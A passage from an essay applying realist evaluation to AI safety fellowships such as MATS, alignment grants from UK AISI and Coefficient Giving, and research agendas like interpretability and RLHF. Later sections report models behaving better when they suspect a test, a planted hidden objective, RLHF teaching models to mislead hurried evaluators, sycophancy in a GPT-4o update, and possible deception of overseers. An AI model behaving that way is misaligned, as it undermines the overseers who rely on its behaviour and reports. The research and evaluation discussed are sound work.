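It may not be possible to separate these mechanisms using one fellowship's records, but programmes combine them differently. SPAR, for example, offers research mentoring remotely, so its participants get supervision without living near potential employers. An evaluator could pool data across programmes to use these differences, but would have to compare people with similar applications because the programmes also attract different applicants.

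### The possibility that selection explains everything

If the programme picked people who would have succeeded anyway, the placement rate could be 80% even if none of the four mechanisms operated. In that case, applicants who narrowly missed selection should do nearly as well as fellows, and placement should rise whenever selection becomes stricter, even if the teaching stays the same.

The evidence that application data predict which fellows will later publish is suggestive at best. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that, given one fellow who later published and one who did not, a model using their application data could tell which was which 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are probably too high, because the model was tested on the same fellows used to build it and the cohorts had only 21 to 87 people. In the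 two latest cohorts, the best predictor was a score for the applicant's earlier publications, so people who had published before tended to publish again.

This shows that fellows differ before they arrive, but the fellowship could still have an effect, because a programme could double everyone's chance of publishing without changing their ranking. To measure that effect, MATS would have to track the publications of people it turned down. It already keeps a tracker with 584 entries for its alumni, so adding 63 people from the waiting list would take little extra work. It would also need to allow them time to publish. In the 2026 analysis, 31 of 33 fellows from one of the older cohorts had published something, compared with 12 of 87 from the newest cohort, who had had about six months.

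The evaluator thought the 30% who would have come unpaid might indicate selection, because people that motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but someone willing to work unpaid must expect to gain something other than money. It may have been a mentor they could not get any other way, in which case the fellowship did help them.

Kidd argues against the selection account. MATS pays less and carries less prestige than a full-time job at a leading AI safety organisation, so he presumes that its fellows would have taken such a job if offered one. This is good evidence that most fellows could not get those jobs at the time, but they might have got one a year later, so it remains unclear whether MATS only accelerated their careers.

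Selection may also explain the results of some fellows but not others. Returning MATS applicants were about 2.4 times as likely as first-time applicants to be ranked by a mentor, and 1.8 times as likely among those who reached the mentors' stage. MATS's analyst describes this as a substantial narrowing, although the gap grew from 9 to 11 percentage points. Someone who applies three times is presumably determined to enter the field, so the fellowship may add less for her than for a first-time applicant who was only curious. Applicants already report on the form whether they have applied before, so an evaluator could compare the fellows in each group with applicants from the same group who narrowly missed selection.

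### Whether the field lacks people or jobs

How much a fellowship adds depends on what employers are short of. Talent programmes make most sense if organisations have posts they can't fill. Many people in the field say they do, while others say that good applicants can't find posts, and there is evidence for both views.

*New talent is coming to AI safety*, based on 25 interviews with professionals trying to enter the field and people who hire, reports that organisations receive hundreds of applications for a post and still leave it open for months. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to advance. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Most of the applicants interviewed had contacted the interviewers after an earlier article on the subject, so frustrated people are probably overrepresented, but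 employers also described receiving plenty of applications.

Interviews by MATS suggest that technical organisations have too few senior researchers who can supervise, and that each of these can supervise only a few juniors. Employers therefore hire people who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. The supply of candidates also varies by type of work. By one estimate, about 20 research fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, while about seven programmes for other roles, such as managing projects or running organisations, would produce around 300. The organisers of a new programme for these other roles say that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract five or fewer. They have an interest in making this claim, but the general pattern is consistent with the MATS interviews.

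Whether the field lacks people or jobs depends on the role, and the answer changes what each mechanism can achieve. Where juniors are plentiful and supervisors scarce, a credential or a useful contact mainly affects which junior gets the post. Extra skill adds a researcher to the field only if she becomes independent enough to work with the supervision employers can spare. The hiring managers in the MATS interviews thought three months was often too short to distinguish people who can work alone from those who do well under close supervision. A fellowship that trains more people than employers can absorb may leave them stuck, as some researchers in the DELTAS Africa consortia were.

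Fellows can also create jobs. MATS reports that about 10% of its earlier alumni have founded AI safety organisations. If those organisations hire, the fellowship has eased the shortage of jobs, and a study that counted only the founders would miss most of that effect. But the founders would still need experienced people, and may hire them away from other organisations.

The evaluator who did the audit suggested measuring the shortage directly, from how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them and how many people apply for each post. Employers who hire a fellow could also report whether they would otherwise have left the post open or hired someone nearly as good. One commenter pointed out that many AI safety jobs do not exist until after the fellows finish. Employers should therefore also report whether they created the post for the fellow.

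### When AI does more of the junior work

Employers' needs may also change before anyone can measure a cohort's results. Kidd says that the most important results of MATS, such as new organisations and leading roles, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear after the programme. The organisations in the MATS interviews expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to run experiments and write code to someone else's plan, because AI would do more of this work. Counting from late 2025, that is between late 2027 and late 2030. An evaluator who followed the summer 2026 applicants for 18 months after the decisions would have results in late 2027, when the change might be starting, and a funder would use them to decide about cohorts in 2028 and later.

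A near-miss comparison would still be valid for its own year, because fellows and near-misses would be looking for work in the same job market. Applying the result to the next cohort would be harder, but knowing which mechanism produced it would help, because automation should affect the four mechanisms differently.

Skills are the part of a fellowship most exposed to advances in AI, though some skills are more exposed than others. Employers in the interviews still mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an established research agenda, but a majority of the technical organisations expected people who can open new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. They also reported that senior engineers get more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accept badly designed code because they can't see what is wrong with it. If that is right, a fellowship that teaches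 fast execution will lose its effect sooner than one that teaches people to judge which experiments are worth running and whether the code is sound.

Recruiters in *New talent is coming to AI safety* described applicants who had tailored their CVs so closely to the post, apparently with AI, that they could not discuss the experience listed. If papers become as easy to produce as CVs, employers might rely more on references from people who have watched the candidate work. That would favour fellowships with close supervision over those that mainly add a line to a CV.

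AI tools could make paid time more useful or less. A fellow using them might finish in three months what used to take a year, so each month of stipend would buy more research. But if the tools let people do a reasonable project in the evenings, fewer people would need to give up their jobs to try the field.

These predictions depend on the employers' forecast, which could be wrong. MATS published similar expectations about hiring in 2024. When a reader later asked how accurate they had been, it replied that it had not formally assessed them but that they seemed broadly right. A programme could easily check the forecast by asking the same employers each year how many juniors they hired, for what work and who supervised them. It could also record results that appear sooner for each cohort, such as marked work samples, interviews in the first three months and the time to a first job. If fellows'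 work samples keep improving but they get fewer interviews, the teaching is probably still effective and the job market has changed. If the samples stop improving relative to those of near-misses, either the programme itself has a problem or the AI tools that everyone uses now do the part it used to teach.

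## Alignment grants and research agendas

Grants leave fewer records than fellowships. Fellowship programmes have applicant scores and can list their alumni, while a grantmaker may have only a proposal, a budget and a final report. But funders also publish calls for proposals, which contain much of a programme theory because the funder has to explain what it will pay for and why. An evaluator can rewrite that explanation as a context-mechanism-outcome configuration to identify the funder's assumptions.

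Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026).

### Bringing in academics from other fields

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with other governments, charities and AI companies. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, most grants would be worth between £50,000 and £1 million, and recipients could also get cloud computing and advice from alignment researchers. UK AISI deliberately chose research areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. It also arranged its priorities as questions for particular disciplines, so that specialists could go straight to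 their own. The configuration behind this seems to be:

Suppose a specialist has methods that suit an alignment problem but lacks compute and contacts in the area. If AISI describes the problem in her field's terms and offers money, compute and an adviser, she will start alignment research because she can see that her skills apply and has the resources to try.

AISI's documents supply every part except the "because" clause, which an evaluator has to infer, as the evaluators of DELTAS Africa did.

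According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. That is good evidence that researchers wanted the money, but some of them already worked on alignment. One funded project, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, applies the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. It fits well with the configuration in which a grant brings researchers into alignment from another field. Another project belongs to LawZero, a non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI. The grant can't have brought LawZero into the field, though it may have paid for staff or compute. An evaluator should therefore separate recipients who had already worked on alignment from those who had not.

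AISI's guidance doesn't mention several conditions that a newcomer probably needs. Her department must value the work, especially if she doesn't have tenure. She may also need access to a leading model's internals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes academics who feel they must join a company to study the best models, and AISI's compute doesn't give her access to models that companies keep closed. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after recipients report on agreed milestones. A university can cover a salary while it waits, but a new non-profit may struggle to.

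A grant-funded researcher needs someone to pay her when the grant ends. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. She may also lose her adviser, as several members of the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project have helped to found Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

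AISI plans to check each final report against the outcomes it agreed with the researchers. This will show whether they did what they promised, but not whether they would have done it without the grant. The 41 shortlisted applicants who were not among the first 60 recipients would make a useful comparison group. Because they also worked with AISI staff to improve their proposals, the comparison would separate the effect of the grant from the effect of that help. By the method used earlier for fellowships, groups of 60 and 41 are large enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 28 percentage points or more in, for example, the share still working on alignment two years later. An evaluator would also need to account for the reviewers' reasons for choosing the 60.

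### Larger plans and new organisations

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million across 21 research areas in its *Request for Proposals* (2025). The grants could pay for anything from computing to a new institute. The funder later closed the call. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it had received no good applications for many important gaps and wanted its staff to spend more time looking for people to fill them.

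Jake Mendel, one of its grantmakers, describes how this can work in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025). Jason Gross, a researcher, asked him for $10,000 to pay for the computing in one experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger and eventually gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, a company that works on proving mathematically that software does what it should. As a configuration:

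> If able researchers have a modest plan, and a grantmaker who understands their field urges them to aim higher and offers the money, then they will found an organisation, because they come to see the larger plan as realistic.

Gross and Agrawal told Mendel that they would have been very unlikely to set such large goals without the grant. Their account is relevant evidence, but they were speaking about their own funder, and Mendel was trying to recruit more grantmakers. He also mentions that a leading start-up programme accepted Theorem and that investors valued it highly. These facts are better evidence that the company can grow than that it makes AI safer. Coefficient Giving warns founders in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a company's revenue won't necessarily track the impact the funder cares about.

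A rival explanation is that Gross had larger ambitions all along but asked for what he thought a funder would pay. If so, publishing larger sums would work as well as a conversation. Coefficient Giving now does this, and its 2026 call for founders lists grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million. An evaluator could check whether applicants who have never spoken to a grantmaker now arrive with ambitious and well-made plans. If they do, applicants probably used to limit their plans to what they expected the funder to accept. If they still need several conversations, Mendel's explanation looks better.

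The configuration also depends on the grantmaker's knowledge. One of Mendel's colleagues commented that without him the team would have made fewer and less effective grants in theory and in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Another commenter thought that most of the funder's grantmakers did not understand the hard parts of alignment well enough to recognise the work that experts on those problems would support. If both are right, the funder gets good proposals in the areas its staff know and misses them elsewhere. Mendel reports that his team tripled in size in a year and made about three times as many grants without losing impact per dollar. But the grantmakers judged the impact of their own grants, and much of the research can't have been finished when they did.

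The founders also need people to hire and, like the MATS alumni who start organisations, may take them from existing ones. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress". Resolution's founders came from AISI and from Timaeus, another alignment organisation. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute Resolution needs. The funder has therefore written one of the contexts, Resolution's ability to hire, into the terms of the grant. This limits the funder's spending if Resolution can't hire, but an evaluator would still have to ask what the previous employers stopped doing when their staff left.

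### Time for one person

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes a fund that began in 2017 and gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. This is almost certainly the Long-Term Future Fund, which donors support through the effective altruism movement. Its theory is the simplest of the three:

> If someone has a research idea but nobody to employ her while she pursues it, and she receives several months' pay, she will produce work that others can judge, because she can give up her other commitments.

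Marius Hobbhahn held a grant from this fund before he joined MATS. He began the research alongside his doctorate and kept his other commitments, so the grant may have helped him in some way other than freeing his time, perhaps by making safety research seem a legitimate use of it.

The fund supplies money but no mentor, office or other fellows, so a recipient needs to know already which problems are worth working on and to have somebody who will read her drafts. She also needs an employer or a second funder afterwards. An evaluator could run the test of paid time suggested earlier by comparing recipients with fellows who had similar records when they applied. The comparison would be biased in favour of the grants if people with clear ideas tend to ask for money and people without them tend to look for a mentor.

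### Who the participants in an agenda are

Realist evaluation is harder to apply to a research agenda because people join and leave as they like, many of them without a grant. An agenda's success also depends partly on whether a technique works on AI models.

Experiments have to test claims about how a model works. If researchers claim that a particular pattern inside a model makes it refuse dangerous requests, they can suppress the pattern and see whether the model stops refusing. Interviewing the researchers would add little, because their opinions don't affect the result. Techniques like this resemble fluoride in the water supply, which works without people's cooperation, more than a campaign to brush teeth, which depends on it. The comparison is less exact when a model can recognise a test and behave differently during it, which is one reason Open Philanthropy wanted to fund research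 on models that only pretend to be aligned. But researchers can still vary the test and run it again, which an evaluator can't do with a fellow's career.

The technique will be used only if researchers choose the topic, engineers build the tool into their systems, and managers act on what they learn from it. These people are the agenda's participants, although most of them never applied for funding. They respond to a resource, usually a finding or a tool, and a realist evaluator can study their reasons just as they would for other participants.

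Either kind of mechanism can work without the other, so developers may ignore a technique that works and researchers may crowd into one that doesn't. Interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a model, has surged. The publication Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the surge "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. The academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe suggested in 2024 that other academics were joining in partly because students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

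This joke implies a mechanism that can be tested. Researchers who chose the topic because students and money were available should switch topics when funders change their lists of topics, while those persuaded by results should switch when the results change. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, the most popular method of finding features inside models. An evaluator could check when researchers began to leave that method and ask them what they had read and what funding they had applied for in the preceding months.

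### Interpretability, from grant to decision

Interpretability research can reduce risk through AI companies only if at least four things happen. Each involves different people and requires different evidence.

| Link | Who has to act | What an evaluator could record |
|---|---|---|
| Funded work | Researchers choosing a topic | What they would have worked on without the grant |
| Usable finding | Researchers testing the method | Whether it beats a cheaper method at the same task |
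| Adoption by a developer | Engineers and safety staff | What the tool replaced, and who asked for it |
| Changed decision | Managers who approve training or release | What they planned to do before they saw the result |

There is reasonable evidence for the first link. Seven of the 21 areas in Open Philanthropy's call were listed under model transparency. A colleague of Mendel's believes that Mendel has funded dozens of projects in interpretability and theory, and that many of the researchers would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. This is a grantmaker's opinion of a colleague's grants, but the researchers' earlier publications would be easy to check. If Hendrycks is right, though, the companies' enthusiasm also influences the grants. An evaluator who found that funded topics matched the developers' interests could not assume that the funded work had created those interests.

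The second link is weaker. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that interpretability had found few real-world applications and had rarely outperformed methods that don't look inside the model. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers reported disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can try to label. The method did worse at spotting harmful intent in users' requests than a simple probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, and the researchers made it a lower priority. The publication Transformer later reported that the company was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work.

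Other results were more encouraging. Also in March 2025, Anthropic described an exercise in which it trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, all with access to the model's internals and training data. The fourth had access to neither and failed. Interpretability helped, but the exercise can't show how much, because the successful teams also had the data.

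Developers have adopted some of the simpler methods. In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that their work on probes had informed the monitors that catch misuse of Gemini, Google's main AI model. They found that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones, so input length is a context in the technical sense. The human mechanism is probably cost, because a probe reuses calculations the model has already made and is therefore much cheaper than using a second model to read every conversation. The configuration would be that when a developer already has to monitor a great many conversations and researchers offer a method that costs almost nothing to run, engineers adopt it because it saves money without letting more misuse through.

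If that is right, companies should be slower to adopt interpretability tools that search a model for hidden goals, because such a search adds an expense and may uncover a reason to delay a product. If companies adopt these tools just as quickly, their safety staff must have more influence than the cost explanation implies. Where cost determines adoption, a grant to make a working method cheaper may do more than a grant to discover another.

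The last link has the least evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it published an assessment that included interpretability work. Its researchers had found patterns inside the model that seemed to represent the suspicion that it was being tested. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often. This was useful to know because it meant the model's good behaviour in tests was partly a response to being tested. The assessment doesn't establish whether Anthropic would have made a different decision about the release without the interpretability work.

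To find out whether interpretability results change release decisions, managers would have to write down their provisional decision before seeing the results, then record what changed. They could do this in a few minutes per release. Outsiders would still depend on the company to publish the record. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff there combed through research papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people took on. An evaluator who finds no published case of a changed decision therefore can't conclude that none occurred.

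Much of the work behind the last two links also seems to have come from the developers' own staff, not from researchers on grants. To claim the Gemini monitors as a result of its interpretability grants, a funder would need to trace a particular idea from the grants to the monitors, not just show that both concern interpretability. It could do this through a citation, for example, or through a former grantee who brought the method to the company when hired.

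### Human feedback, and an effect that changes sign

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a good test of realist evaluation because developers adopted it almost universally and researchers still disagree about whether it made AI safer. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. The technical mechanism is that training strengthens whatever the evaluators approve of.

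Human feedback improves a model when evaluators can recognise a good answer. In 2022 OpenAI reported that it had used human feedback to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and that people preferred this model's answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

When evaluators can't check an answer, the same mechanism rewards answers that only look good. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 by giving people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, people approved more of the model's answers, but the model was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

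The evaluators' wishes can also be part of the context. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, using an additional training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. Many people enjoy being agreed with, so this could happen without users being deceived.

A single configuration covers these cases. RLHF strengthens whatever the people giving feedback approve of, so it makes the model better if they can tell whether an answer is good and want it to be, and can make the model worse otherwise. Open Philanthropy expects the context to change as AI improves. It warns that sufficiently capable systems could subvert RLHF by deceiving the people who oversee them, or by finding ways to score well without doing what those people want. Measuring only today's average effect would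 not alert a funder to this risk.

The dispute is also about how companies responded to RLHF, which helped turn erratic text generators into products that millions of people wanted to use. Critics argue that this drew money into building more powerful systems before anyone knew how to control them. Whether they are right depends on how much later the companies would have had a popular product without RLHF, and on what safety researchers would have done with the extra time. Experiments on models can't answer either question. An evaluator could ask the engineers what alternatives they had tried and how well those worked, but they would be recalling events from years ago and might want to justify their part in them.

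The two kinds of mechanism can have opposite effects. RLHF could make each model safer to use and still increase the overall danger by bringing more powerful models sooner. People could agree about the results of every experiment and still disagree about the size of the second effect.

### What nearer results can establish

The main objection to evaluating alignment grants and research agendas is that funders most want to prevent a catastrophe, and nobody can soon observe whether they have. Coefficient Giving tells founders to expect "limited feedback loops" and describes the outcome as "nearly impossible to measure". Even if powerful AI arrives and does no great harm, it will be hard to tell whether alignment research was the reason. Ryan Kidd of MATS adds that shorter-term measures might be highly misleading, citing the disagreement over RLHF.

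The usual reply is that evaluators can study the nearer links instead. They can find out whether an economist took up alignment, whether other researchers could reproduce a finding, whether a developer adopted it, and whether a manager changed a decision. Evaluators of the British aid programme on research evidence made a similar substitution, asking whether officials used evidence rather than whether the resulting policies made anyone better off.

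This reply is strongest when a step in the causal chain fails. Suppose interpretability is meant to reduce risk by helping companies catch dangerous models before release, but no company uses it to examine models. The funder then knows that this route isn't working, without having measured the risk of catastrophe. It can pay for tools that are easier to use, pay for access to the models, or stop funding the work. Agendas that reach policy-makers or other researchers instead of developers would need a different chain, and a failure in one chain doesn't rule out the others.

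The reply is much weaker when every link holds. RLHF's overall effect on risk is still disputed, even though it would be an outstanding success by the four links in the table, since researchers found that it worked, developers adopted it and it changed how they built their products. So when a chain ends in "changed decision", evaluators have to specify which decisions changed and why the change should improve safety. "The company delayed a release until it had fixed a fault that the tool revealed" is better evidence than "the company used the tool".

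Some agendas also depend on a context that doesn't exist yet. Open Philanthropy wanted techniques that would still work on systems far more capable than people, and suspected that many current ones would fail there. Tests on current models may not show whether a technique would work on such systems. Researchers can partly simulate that context. Wen and colleagues in effect did so by limiting the time people had to check an answer, and Anthropic by planting an objective in a model for its teams to find. But a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arises by itself, and nobody knows how closely a hurried person judging today's model resembles an expert judging a far more capable one.

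Shorter-term results may not all point in the same direction either. Resolution says it will either speed up progress towards alignment that people can be more confident in, or find evidence and obstacles that show why alignment is hard. Both would be valuable, but a funder who counts either as success needs to decide beforehand what would count as failure. Failure might mean that after three years Resolution has published a good deal, but the people who decide how to train models have neither used its work nor become more cautious.

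The pace and size of grants make comparison harder. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for an institute to involve mathematicians in AI safety, and Resolution's $160 million took six weeks. No comparison group exists for a grant of that size. Before it pays, the funder can still ask for a short context-mechanism-outcome configuration and, for each link, a result that would make it doubt the claim. AISI already has part of this, because its staff helped shortlisted applicants sharpen their theories of change. If it kept those documents, it could compare them with the final reports and see which parts of each theory the researchers had dropped.
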